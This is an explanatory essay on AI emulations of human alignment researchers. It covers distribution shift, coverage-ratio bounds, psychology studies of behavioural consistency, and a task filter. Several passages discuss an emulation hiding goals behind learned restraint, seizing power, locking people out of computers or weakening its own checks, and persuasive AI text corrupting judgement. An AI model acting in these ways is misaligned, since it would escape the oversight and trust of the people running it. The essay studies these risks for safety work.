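# Keeping emulated researchers within situations their human original could plausibly face

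## Emulated researchers and why their situation matters

An emulated researcher, or emulation, is an AI system meant to act as a particular human researcher, its original, would. The idea comes mainly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than any human. Many people in the field fear that humans will lose control of AI before anyone understands it well enough to prevent this. A good researcher copied into software could work faster than a biological brain, and in as many copies as the hardware could run.

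*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) summarizes the plan as running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. The participants in this dialogue included Anders Sandberg, who co-authored a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. The host gave trust as a second reason for the plan. Ordinary training may leave an AI system with aims that nobody intended, whereas a copy of a person would start with that person's character, which colleagues may have known for years.

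Developers can also automate alignment research without emulating a human. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses AI systems that do empirical alignment work and help improve the methods for evaluating AI. Confidence in these systems rests largely on the evaluations. With an emulation, much of the confidence rests on one person's history of good conduct, which raises the question of how much confidence that history can justify.

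Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes an exchange that began in late 2022. Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined training a large language model to act exactly as an alignment researcher called Alice would. They agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, because she reliably avoids plainly dangerous acts, but disagreed about whether training would produce such an imitation.

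Suppose Alice studies the inner workings of neural networks, and ten years of code, notebooks, messages and filmed meetings document her work. She reruns experiments that come out suspiciously well, reports mistakes she finds in her own published work, and asks a colleague before she does anything she can't undo. A developer uses the data on her conduct, called the record, to build an emulation of her.

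### Three ways to imitate Alice

The most ambitious way is to copy her brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as its target by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It uses "simulation" for a model that matches only the outputs. Building an emulation would mean recording the activity of living neurons, then preserving the brain after death, slicing and imaging it, tracing every connection, and fitting a computer model to both sets of data.

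Nobody has emulated a human being, or even a fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, presented a map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, made by HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. Hobbyists soon posted videos of the "fly" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength and delay or the electrical properties of each cell. The "fly" that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber made little use of what it saw. Its maker had overtrained it on a single track, and it failed on others.

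For humans the gap is far wider. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and that researchers had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* roughly estimates that imaging one whole human brain within ten years would take 600,000 microscopes and $120 billion. The estimate falls to about $3 billion if faster X-ray imaging shows enough detail, which nobody yet knows.

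An easier way is to learn from Alice's behaviour without modelling her brain. Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) describes a set-up for a group of people, which carries over to one person. The developer puts them in a house with a computer, shows them images, videos and other material, and logs what they type. Each keystroke is an action, and everything that reaches them between actions is an observation. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on the actions and observations so far. Once the policy predicts well enough, the developer freezes it and runs many fast copies.

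No laboratory has publicly shown such a policy for a working researcher, but the raw material for one is accumulating. クラウド Watch's *自分の仕事を教えたら不要になる AIが人間を“蒸留”する時代* (2026), a column in the Japanese trade press, covered Meta's introduction of software that collects the workflows of all its employees. Brain data could add to such a record. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes giving the learner neural and other bodily measurements, which would make a person's next action much easier to predict, and then making those measurements steadily more out of date so that the learner can't just read off a choice already made. Projects of roughly this kind are only starting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain in general on about 14,000 hours of imaging from some 100 people, or around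 140 hours per person, collected over five years.

Language models that write as a named person already exist. The developer takes a model trained on a huge body of other people's text and either trains it further on one person's writing or puts that writing into its instructions. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He thought the likeness good enough to let more than 1,000 employees talk to it. Staff at a games-media company in Shandong put questions to the avatar of a former colleague, according to People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026). These systems answer questions in a person's manner, which is much less than doing years of research in that person's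 place.

These products also have the weakest claim of any kind of imitation to act like the original in a new situation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary, which convincingly reproduces the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true brain emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. A decade of Alice's notebooks and meetings is a much richer source, but the same limit applies.

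### What a record leaves open

The examples from which a machine-learning system learns are called its training data. The distribution of those examples is which situations occur among them and how often. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encountered in training and those it encounters in use. This happened to the Beat Saber fly as soon as the track changed.

A good score on Alice's record doesn't guarantee that the emulation will act like her in situations outside it. Let D be the distribution of situations in the record, Q the distribution the emulation meets at work, and e(s) the chance that it acts differently from Alice in situation s. Training lowers the average of e over D. Suppose this average has reached 1 in 1,000. If no situation is more than 20 times as common under Q as under D, the average of e over Q is at most 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. But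 if a tenth of the situations under Q never occur under D, the emulation could act unlike Alice in all of them and its average over D would still be 1 in 1,000. It may still act like her in many of these situations, since learned systems often cope well with inputs they never saw.

The problem behind the arithmetic is that Alice's recorded acts could have come from several different dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Suppose she has never used a password a colleague left lying on a desk. She may respect other people's accounts, or she may expect to be caught. Either would explain her conduct in the office, and they would lead her to act differently only where nobody could catch her.

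Soares gives an extreme example of this. An Alice who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips would not murder passers-by for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips in her actual circumstances. A learner could therefore predict the real Alice's restraint quite well without having picked up the decency behind it.

### The argument for familiar ground

The case for watching an emulation's situation runs as follows.

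1. In the situations her colleagues have seen, Alice has acted well.
2. In those situations, a good emulation acts as she did, and so it acts well too.
3. Work at high speed, in many copies or on new kinds of AI may put the emulation into situations unlike any of those.
4. From the first two points nobody can infer what Alice would do there, or whether the emulation would do the same.

The last step can fail in two ways. In an imitation failure, the emulation departs from Alice by not acting well where she would have. In a failure of the original, the emulation matches Alice perfectly, but she would have acted badly too. We can tell these apart by asking what the real Alice would do in the same situation. When people imagine imitations plotting or doubting their own reality, Cohen recommends asking much the same question, which is whether the real humans would do that if someone called them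 in to choose the action.

Many imitation failures would be harmless. Karnofsky describes an imitation that runs out of Alice-like ideas and wanders aimlessly, decoding a neuron it has already decoded or writing at length for no reason. Soares expects the dangerous case, in which the system has learned the general human skills of gaining knowledge, resources and room for manoeuvre, but has learned Alice's restraint only as far as her ordinary circumstances tested it. Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this difficulty at about 85 percent, but himself thought the outcome possible and much less likely.

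Cohen and Hutter are optimistic in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people extremely badly, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen also argued that a learner would quickly rule out that its subject is a ruthless master planner, because the people it observes don't take over the world.

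The paperclip example is a reply to that last point, since a patient planner in Alice's position would look much like Alice. The broader argument is harder to dismiss. An emulation can't take total control in one step, and the early steps of a power grab are closer to ordinary life, where the imitation is good and a departure would stand out. That is reassuring about an emulation with Alice's usual tasks and access, but less so about one whose job gives it sweeping access to other AI systems on its first day, because no researcher's record contains much experience with such access.

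An emulation can fail even if the copying is flawless, because the original might fail in the same situation. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that people are not reliably safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that their imitations would inherit this. One asked whether emulations in charge of other emulations might develop ambitions of their own, or panic when they worked out what they were. Cohen thought these worries were real but much smaller than those about AI in general, provided the people being imitated were well adjusted. Psychologists have long disputed how far good adjustment in one setting carries over to another.

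Imitation failures and failures of the original need different remedies. A longer record or a finer brain scan can reduce imitation failures, but neither fixes a fault in Alice, which a better copy reproduces more exactly. Comparing the emulation's choices with hers will expose an imitation failure but miss a failure of the original, because the emulation then makes the same choices she does.

The method of copying also affects whether an emulated researcher is likely to fail as the original would or because the imitation is poor. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a brain simulation should carry over to new tasks because the same brain is doing them, while a system that has only learned to predict a person may not. An accurate brain emulation would thus fail mainly in ways the original could, and the same essay concedes that someone could ruin one by running it 10,000 times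 faster than everything around it until it went insane. But even a careful scan could yield a poor imitation over time. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* raises the possibility of an upload that can't form new memories because the software fails to reproduce how connections between neurons change. For policies learned from behaviour, and for language models that write as one person, both kinds of failure are possible, and experiments on such models have begun to show how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

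An acceptable situation could be defined as either a familiar one or a plausible one. A familiar situation resembles those in the record in the features that affect how Alice acts, so there is direct evidence of how she behaves and of how well the emulation matches her. A plausible situation is one she could meet in an actual human life, whether or not the record contains it. If Alice has never had to report a close friend for fraud, her emulation may get it wrong, but people do face that choice, and others can judge how someone like her would respond. Working alone for three hundred years meets neither standard, because there are no human cases to judge from. To hold an emulation to either standard, a developer can limit its tasks, subject matter, perceived surroundings, and the speed and length of its working life, and can have it consult the living Alice when something unfamiliar comes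 up.

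## When a new situation is close enough to the old ones

A developer who wants to keep Alice's emulation in familiar situations has to judge whether each new task is familiar enough. No task repeats an old one exactly. Nobody would expect Alice to turn dishonest because of a newer software version, a request from a different colleague, or a bug in another file, but other differences matter a great deal. There are at least three ways to test whether a new case is close enough, and they can give different results for the same case.

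Under the record test, a case is close enough if Alice's record contains similar ones. Under the life test, it is close enough if she could meet it in an actual human life, which is the standard for a plausible situation. Under the input test, it is close enough if nobody could tell the emulation's inputs (the messages, images and files that reach it) from inputs the living Alice might receive.

Reviewing a colleague's code passes all three tests. Reporting a close friend for fraud fails the record test if Alice has never had to do it, but passes the life test. If the developer runs a thousand copies of the emulation and gives each an ordinary morning's work, the case fails the life test, because no human has ever been one of a thousand copies. But it passes the input test, because each copy sees only a bug report and two messages from a colleague.

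The reverse can happen when an ordinary task is delivered in an unusual way. A colleague's answer to a question about a failed experiment is plausible. But if the emulation runs a hundred times faster than the colleague, an answer that took ten minutes to write arrives after more than sixteen hours of the emulation's subjective time. Alice has sometimes waited that long for an answer, but she has never had to wait that long for all of them.

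### What drives behaviour and what we can check

An emulation's behaviour depends on the inputs it receives. The frozen policy in *Just Imitate Humans?* is π(a | h), the probability of keystroke a after the history h of screen contents and earlier keystrokes. The world affects the policy only through h, so if a real office and a simulated one produce the same history, the policy acts with the same probabilities in both. The same reasoning applies to a brain emulation, except that h must also include the brain's starting state.

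No one can make an emulation's situations at work exactly match ordinary human ones, but a close match still limits how much its behavior can differ. Suppose a judge sees an input history and has to guess whether it came from the emulation's work or from some range of ordinary human situations, with the two sources equally likely. If the best possible judge is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, then the chance that the emulation takes any given kind of action differs between the two settings by at most δ. For example, if the best judge is right 51 percent of the time, δ is 0.02. An emulation that would falsify a result in 1 percent of the ordinary histories would then do so in at most 3 percent of those at work.

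The condition is stricter than it looks. It isn't established just because a panel of people can't tell the histories apart, since the emulation may respond to regularities that people miss, such as the exact spacing of timestamps. The guess also concerns the whole history, so a flaw too faint to notice in one message may be obvious after ten thousand. What an emulation might then conclude about itself is a separate problem.

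The input test compares the emulation only with itself. Even a perfect pass shows only that the emulation will act at work as it would on the same inputs in a human setting, and Alice might act differently. Checking this requires comparing the emulation's choices with hers, which can come only from the record or from asking her directly.

The number of cases in a record limits what it can establish. Suppose it contains k cases of some kind and Alice acted well in all of them. If the cases are independent and her true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^k. By the usual convention, we reject any p that makes this probability less than 5 percent, which leaves rates up to roughly 3/k. Forty clean cases are thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent, and 3,000 with up to about 0.1 percent. With no cases, p could be anything. The same calculation applies to the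 emulation if the developer keeps k cases out of training and checks whether it chooses as she did.

The life test relies on weaker evidence, which is how other people have acted in such cases and someone's opinion of how closely Alice resembles them. This evidence is useful mostly for predicting what Alice would do, and it says little about whether the emulation would do the same.

The developer's record can also mislead, because a log of Alice's screen leaves out many of the inputs she receives. She may hold off on a large computing job because she has just seen a technician at work in the server room. The log shows only an empty queue and an unexplained wait, which a learner will treat as chance. Her emulation could later receive exactly what the log would have shown and start the job while the technician is working on the machine. Filming meetings and the corridor would help, but the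 record will always miss some of what influenced her.

A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that imitation would need an impractically detailed model of the human mind. Cohen replied that, because a policy only responds to its inputs, a learner has to model people only in the scenarios they will be in. If the input is a video and a question about whether anything in it looks suspicious, the learner needn't work out how the same people would run an espionage service. This makes imitation easier, but the method then depends on limiting the emulation's work to those scenarios. A developer who later has the same policy run an espionage service is relying on behaviour that training never had to get right.

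### The coverage ratio

Let D again be the distribution of situations in the record, Q the distribution at work, and e(s) the chance that the emulation acts differently from Alice in situation s. The coverage ratio of s is

w(s) = Q(s) / D(s)

A high ratio means the record covers s poorly. At a ratio of 1, s makes up the same share of the work as of the record. At 20, s is twenty times as common in the work as in the record. If s occurs in the work but never in the record, the ratio is infinite.

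The average error at work is the sum of Q(s)e(s) over all situations, which equals the sum of D(s)w(s)e(s). The earlier figure of 2 percent assumed that w(s) never exceeds 20. In practice some of the work will have a ratio above any limit C that a developer would like to use. Call the share of such work u. Then

average error at work ≤ C × (average error on the record) + u

because at worst the emulation gets all of that share wrong. With an error of 1 in 1,000 on the record, C = 20 and u = 3 percent, the bound is 5 percent. A perfect score on the record would still leave 3 percent. These figures are ceilings and not forecasts.

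To use these formulas, we have to decide what counts as one situation. If we describe situations down to the wording of each message, nothing at work has happened before, so every ratio is infinite, while if we describe them only as "Alice is at her computer", the record covers nearly everything. A useful description is coarse enough for situations to recur but fine enough that, within each kind, the cases at work resemble the recorded ones in whatever affects Alice's choice.

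The ratio can easily mislead when the category is too broad. Requests for access to a dataset might make up 5 percent of both the record and the work, a reassuring ratio of 1. But if 1 in 100 of the recorded requests came from someone without permission, and half of those at work do, the ratio for requests without permission is 50.

### Five common features that never coincide

A situation can be new even when everything in it is ordinary. Imagine that Alice's record contains 10,000 decisions and that the developer describes each by five yes-or-no features:

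- there is a deadline that day
- the step can't be undone
- no colleague is available to ask
- she has full control of a shared computing cluster
- the result bears on a claim she has published

Each feature is present in a fifth of the decisions.

If the features were independent, all five would coincide in 0.2⁵ of the decisions, or about three times in the record. But Alice asks a colleague before she does anything she can't undo, so she schedules such steps for hours when somebody is around. Without this habit, we would expect 400 decisions in which the step was irreversible and nobody was available. With it, there are only 20, and in each of them she waited until morning. If each of the other three features is independently present in a fifth of those 20, the expected number of decisions with all five is 0.16. The most likely count is zero, and we assume that count here.

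The emulation works around the clock and makes 500 decisions a day. Each of the five features is present in 40 percent of those decisions, and all five occur together in 2 percent, or ten decisions a day. A developer who checks the features one at a time finds a coverage ratio of 2 for each, which looks excellent, but the ratio for the combination is infinite.

Whether this matters depends on how Alice decides. She may follow a rule against taking irreversible steps alone, in which case the 20 nights when she waited are good evidence and the other three features are irrelevant. Or each feature may put pressure on her, and she would give way if all five occurred together, which has never happened. Both explanations fit all 10,000 decisions. The habits that make Alice worth copying also keep her out of the situations that would strain those habits most, so her record doesn't include them.

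More data helps only slowly. Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, but twenty have more than a million, of which 10,000 decisions could cover at most 1 percent. The developer could instead stage the missing case by putting the living Alice under a real deadline with nobody to ask. That works only for cases that pass the life test, and less well if she guesses that the case is staged.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a simple learned system that failed in this way. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training it succeeded about 95 percent of the time. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and continued to the right-hand wall, still skilfully jumping gaps and avoiding enemies. It had often seen coins and the middle of levels,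 but never a coin in the middle of a level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than chance at identifying when the agent needed help. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually study.

Plaut argues that training data alone can't settle such cases. A robot that learned to make coffee on clear counters can't tell whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Wider training would deal with vases, but it can't cover everything, partly because new situations keep arising after training. An emulation is slightly better off, since there is a fact about what Alice would do with the vase, and while she is alive somebody can ask her.

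### What a language model has already seen

It is hard even to say what D is for an emulation built on a language model because, as Plaut notes, most developers don't release their training text. Researchers therefore often use a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for unfamiliarity.

Even full access to the text would not settle whether a new situation is close enough to the old ones. A weather model that learned from temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees is clearly outside its training range at 45, but passages of text have no such scale. Almost any request of a few hundred words is a new string of words, and most such requests cause no trouble. Language models turn text into long lists of numbers, and one can compute the distances between these lists, but it isn't clear which distances correspond to differences that matter for conduct.

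Another option is to measure how improbable a passage is under the model. This is nearly circular, because it explains the model's failures on unfamiliar text by the model's own unfamiliarity with it. It can also mislead for an emulation, which has learned from an enormous amount of other people's text as well as from Alice's record. Suppose the emulation discovers that it could lock everyone else out of a laboratory's computers. This scene is not improbable under the model, because thrillers are full of similar ones, but Alice's notebooks contain none. The coverage ratio relevant to her conduct has her record in the denominator, and where that record is empty, the model may fall back on how people in general, or characters in thrillers, behave.

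This suggests measuring coverage against Alice's record alone. Ten years of one person's work is a lot of material, but a team could search and label it, which is hardly possible for the text used to train a large language model. The labels would still have to describe the right features.

### Which features count

Psychologists have studied much the same question for a century by testing how well people's behavior in one situation predicts their behavior in another. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) recounts how researchers from the 1920s onwards measured whether, for example, the people who were most conscientious in one situation were also the most conscientious in the next. The correlations were typically low, though above zero.

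Average behavior is much more consistent than single responses. If responses in single situations correlate at r, a standard formula gives the correlation between two averages of n situations each as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2 and n = 20, that is 0.83. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found this contrast in everyday life, using reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, or about 84 each. Single responses were seldom highly consistent, while average levels tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations. Alice's colleagues know how she behaves on average, but the single response matters more for an emulation that can do irreversible things.

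In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued that research of this kind gives little support to global traits, such as honesty or courage that people show reliably across very different situations. Small changes in circumstances often make a large difference to whether people help or cheat. He thought the evidence does support local traits, which are stable over time but narrow. Someone may be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but not when facing other dangers. On this view, Alice may be honest about errors in her published papers, but that would be weak evidence of how she would handle an error in a rival's paper.

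The main reply is that people do behave in stable ways across situations, if we group situations by how the person interprets them. The best-known evidence predates Doris's book. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) studied children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp, and Mischel and Shoda give a full account of the study. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted situations by place and activity, such as woodwork or the dining hall. This team asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with another child or an adult.

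The team chose five situations from these: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer making a friendly approach, an adult giving praise, an adult giving a warning, and an adult imposing a time-out. Observers then followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. For each child, the researchers calculated how far behaviour in each situation was above or below the norm for that situation. They calculated this profile separately for two sets of encounters and correlated the two.

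If a child's ups and downs were noise, the profiles would have correlated at zero on average. The mean correlations were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children after an adult's warning, but less so than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28's verbal aggression peaked when a peer was friendly. An overall aggression score would miss this difference, and so would an emulation that had learned only the children's averages.

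When the team looked at only the three unpleasant situations, the correlations persisted for verbal aggression (0.48) and compliance (0.45), so the children were reliably distinguishing between situations that an adult might group together as unpleasant. For whining, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is no better than noise. The right grouping of situations thus seems to depend on the behaviour one wants to predict.

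Doris could accept much of this. A child who reliably lashes out at warnings and keeps calm with friendly peers has, in effect, two local traits. The disagreement is over how far such patterns extend to new situations. Mischel and Shoda hold that a pattern should carry over to new places that share the features the person responds to, as when someone sensitive to rejection gets upset whenever a partner is critical or inattentive. The camp data are more direct evidence that patterns are stable over time than that they carry over to new places, because both sets of encounters came from the same camp and summer.

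Two later projects measured similarity itself. Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, describes two laboratory experiments by Furr and Funder (2004), who observed people's behaviour directly. In one, each participant spent five minutes on a couch with a stranger of the opposite sex, on two occasions. The two situations were objectively the same, but participants who saw them as more alike behaved more consistently. The other experiment varied the partner and the task, and people behaved more consistently when these stayed the same. Furr and Funder thought the effect of similarity was so strong that it "nearly qualifies as a law of human behavior".

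Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, studied the question outside the laboratory. On four visits over several weeks, 202 undergraduates each described four situations from their own lives. Typical situations were a midterm exam, a softball game with a sister and dinner with a boyfriend. The students rated each situation on 81 features, such as whether it might cause anxiety or whether somebody was under threat, and rated their own behaviour in it on 67 more. For any two situations, the correlation between a student's situation ratings measures how similar the situations were, and the correlation between the behaviour ratings measures how consistently the student behaved.

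Even two behaviour descriptions picked at random from the whole sample correlated at 0.23, because some behaviours are common in nearly everyone and others are rare. Two from the same student correlated at 0.41 on average. Students whose four situations were more alike also reported more consistent behaviour, with a correlation of 0.66. Across the six possible pairs of situations within each student's life, similarity and consistency correlated at 0.63 on average. The relationship was positive for more than 87 percent of students and negative for the rest, reaching −0.88 for one. With only six overlapping pairs per person, some of these exceptions are probably noise.

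A weakness of the study is that each student described both the situation and their behaviour in one sitting, so a passing mood could have affected both descriptions. Sherman and colleagues also had outside raters score each situation from the student's brief written description. Similarity based on these scores predicted consistency at only 0.33, and added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the students' own ratings. This may be an artefact of the method, or people may respond only to a situation as they perceive it. The couch experiment supports the second explanation, because the situations were the same and observers recorded the behaviour.

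Similarity between situations has not always predicted consistent behavior. Sherman cites a 1982 study by Lord in which agreed ratings of similarity failed to predict how consistently conscientious people were. Shoda, Mischel and Wright had more success in 1993, when they compared situations by the competencies each one demanded. Those competencies may be among the more useful features for comparing a researcher's situations. For example, finding a bug and telling its author about it belong to the same task but require quite different abilities.

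### From these studies to a copy of Alice

The findings give a developer some reason to group situations by how Alice sees them, and less reason to rely on a list of job titles or software tools. The developer could borrow the students' rating scheme, asking Alice to rate a sample of situations from her record and a sample of the tasks planned for her emulation, and then closely examine any planned task that resembled nothing in the record. No one has validated this procedure for emulations. Her ratings also wouldn't predict what the emulation will do when it interprets a task differently from her, for example if she takes a request as serious and it takes the request as a joke.

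The studies also help a little in choosing whom to copy. Even at equal similarity, the students who behaved more consistently tended to describe themselves as dependable, calm and ethically consistent. The correlations were only around 0.1 to 0.2, too small to predict much about any one person. People's general belief in their own consistency is also an uncertain guide. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students, some of whom thought of themselves as consistently conscientious. These students were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest, but their patterns of variation were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5 compared with almost zero for the others. If Alice calls herself conscientious, we might expect her to be careful in some situations and careless in others, with the same pattern each time.

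All of these studies concern everyday conduct, but the acts that would do the most damage in an emulation are rare. Even with 167 hours of observation per child, the camp researchers could not compute the stability of physical aggression across all five situations, because only one child all summer was physically aggressive when praised by an adult. Alice's ten-year record is much longer, but if she has never had the chance to sabotage a project unseen, its length does not help predict whether she would.

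The people in these studies were also all living ordinary human lives. Even the least similar pair of situations that any student reported came from a few weeks at one university, and nobody had worked alone for three hundred years or shared a job with a thousand copies of themselves. Behaviour became less consistent as situations became less alike. If that trend continued into situations no human has met, Alice's past conduct would predict her behaviour less and less well, but the trend doesn't show whether she would act better or worse.

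## Limiting tasks and subject matter

The most direct way to keep an emulation's situations close to its original's past is to choose its tasks. Laboratories already decide who gets which project, and someone could check each request before it reaches Alice's emulation. This filter and the sorting of tasks described after it are untested illustrations for Alice's case and don't come from published work.

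### A filter on requests

A reviewer who knows Alice's record takes each request through five questions.

1. *What does the request ask for?* Finding out why a small network mistakes sixes for eights is Alice's ordinary work. Choosing which of two networks to shut down draws on the same knowledge, but she has never made such a choice.
2. *Which materials come with it?* The reviewer checks who or what produced the code, data and messages, as well as what is in them.
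3. *What will people use the answer for?* Alice has often estimated error rates for workshop papers. She has never done so knowing that a company would release a product on the strength of her figure.
4. *Who else is involved?* Alice is used to colleagues, students and the occasional hostile referee, but not to negotiating with AI systems or supervising copies of herself.
5. *What power does the emulation get?* This includes passwords, money, computing time and control over other systems, and it matters whether anyone can undo what the emulation does with them.

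For each answer, the reviewer searches the record for similar cases. If it contains many and Alice acted well in them, the feature counts as familiar. If it contains none, but a person could plausibly face such a case, the reviewer can stage it for the living Alice or pass the decision to her. If no human has faced anything like it, the reviewer changes the request or turns it down.

The reviewer then looks at the request as a whole, because five familiar features may never have occurred together. The reviewer also considers earlier requests, because an emulation that drafts the criteria for releasing a model on Monday and scores the candidates on Tuesday has come close to choosing the model without being asked to.

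The reviewer will let some unfamiliar requests through and stop some familiar ones. Suppose 10 percent of requests are unfamiliar, and the reviewer stops 90 percent of these but also 20 percent of the familiar ones. Of every 100 requests, 73 get through, and one of those is unfamiliar. If the emulation's error on the record is 1 in 1,000 and the familiar work that gets through has a coverage ratio of at most 20, the ceiling on its average error is about 3.4 percent, compared with 12 percent without a filter. A much stricter reviewer, who stops 99 percent of the unfamiliar requests and half of the familiar ones, lowers the ceiling only to about 2.2 percent and sends away more than half of the work.

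### Six alignment tasks

| Task | Unfamiliar feature | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating a published experiment | None | Accepts it |
| Analysing a small network | None, unless the result will help certify a large system | Accepts it, after checking the use |
| Reviewing a proof | The materials, if an AI system wrote a very long proof | Accepts the part a human referee could do |
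| Red-teaming a stronger model | The materials and the other party | Accepts it only if the model's replies stay hidden |
| Studying the emulation's own design | The materials, the use and possibly the power | Refuses it |
| Deciding on deployment | The act and the power | Asks for a memo instead |

A lot of everyday alignment research resembles the first two tasks. Alice has rerun many experiments, including some whose results she badly wanted to be true, and her emulation needs only an ordinary computing account to do the same.

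Whether a proof is suitable for the emulation to referee depends on its author and length. Alice has refereed papers with proofs of ten or twenty pages, all by people. Nobody can keep a 2,000-page proof in mind, and one from an AI system may contain invalid steps that look convincing. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify the steps. The emulation can then compare the definitions and the final theorem with the claims in the accompanying paper, a task small enough for a human reader.

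Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem before someone exploits it. Alice has done this with models that were easy to fool, but a much stronger model could write replies more persuasive than anything in her record. To keep the emulation from reading such replies, a simple program could run the test inputs the emulation writes and report only whether the model broke a rule that people set in advance. However, this finds only the kinds of misbehaviour somebody thought of beforehand, while a good tester often notices something odd in a reply that breaks no rule.

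The clearest case for refusal is the study of the emulation's own design. The nearest human parallels, a doctor who treats herself and a neuroscientist who looks at a scan of her own brain, are remote because neither has a complete working description of her own mind or can edit it by the next morning. If the emulation found a change that made it faster but less inclined to check its results, nothing in Alice's record would show what she would recommend.

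Alice has advised release committees but never made the final decision. Writing a memo that sets out the evidence for and against a release is therefore familiar work for her emulation, as long as the committee really makes the decision. If the committee has approved the emulation's last fifty recommendations without discussion, the emulation has the power that the reviewer meant to withhold.

### Hazardous subject matter

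A subject can be dangerous even if it is familiar to the emulation, as a deadly pathogen may be to an emulated virologist. An unfamiliar subject can also be harmless, such as medieval tax law for Alice's emulation. A developer therefore needs a second check, for danger, even on requests that pass the filter. Some subjects are hazardous because a leaked answer could hurt people. The usual precautions for human researchers apply to these, such as restricted access and a second person's approval. Other material is hazardous because it could corrupt the judgement of whoever studies it.

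Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) gives a reason to take the danger to judgement seriously. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. Well-meaning AI systems might then corrupt people's values by accident, and hostile ones might do it deliberately. In the discussion that followed, Dai suggested that humans probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, surrounded by inputs that lead to a lot of bad behaviour.

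One commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong at all, since they are the standard for alignment purposes. Dai answered that our values probably just produce random responses outside the region where they make sense, and that it doesn't seem right to treat those responses as what someone really wants.

Another commenter thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks. They expected people's intuitive judgements to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but argued that people can also reason explicitly and know what they know, which should let them detect a strange input. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures extremely close to their training data.

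Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually lead to correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for a small fraction of humans. Until then it can often be wrong, and some false arguments are extremely persuasive. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and a person feels confused when the two conflict. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, and even a person who notices the confusion may not know how to respond safely.

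The reply seems right about a researcher who has time to think and a sceptical colleague to consult, but weaker about one who has to judge a thousand pages of argument from a system more capable than any person. It also overlooks that a policy learned from Alice's behaviour may have picked up the conclusions she typed without the unease that made her stop and reread, because her record shows that unease only as a pause or a deleted sentence. A cautious developer would keep the emulation away from text that an AI system has optimised to persuade, and would use harmless examples to test whether it hesitates where she does.

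### When the request changes the author

An unusual request to a language model that writes as Alice can also change whom the model is imitating. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such a model as a predictor that infers what kind of world would contain a given text, then continues with what would most likely come next there. The user can get useful work from it by conditioning, which means supplying text that describes circumstances in which a human would have written what the user wants. The opening lines of Alice's notebook for next Tuesday are a condition of this kind.

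The wording of a prompt matters a great deal. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, which is probably how most documents under that heading would continue. When they labelled the text a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution, though neither text contained one.

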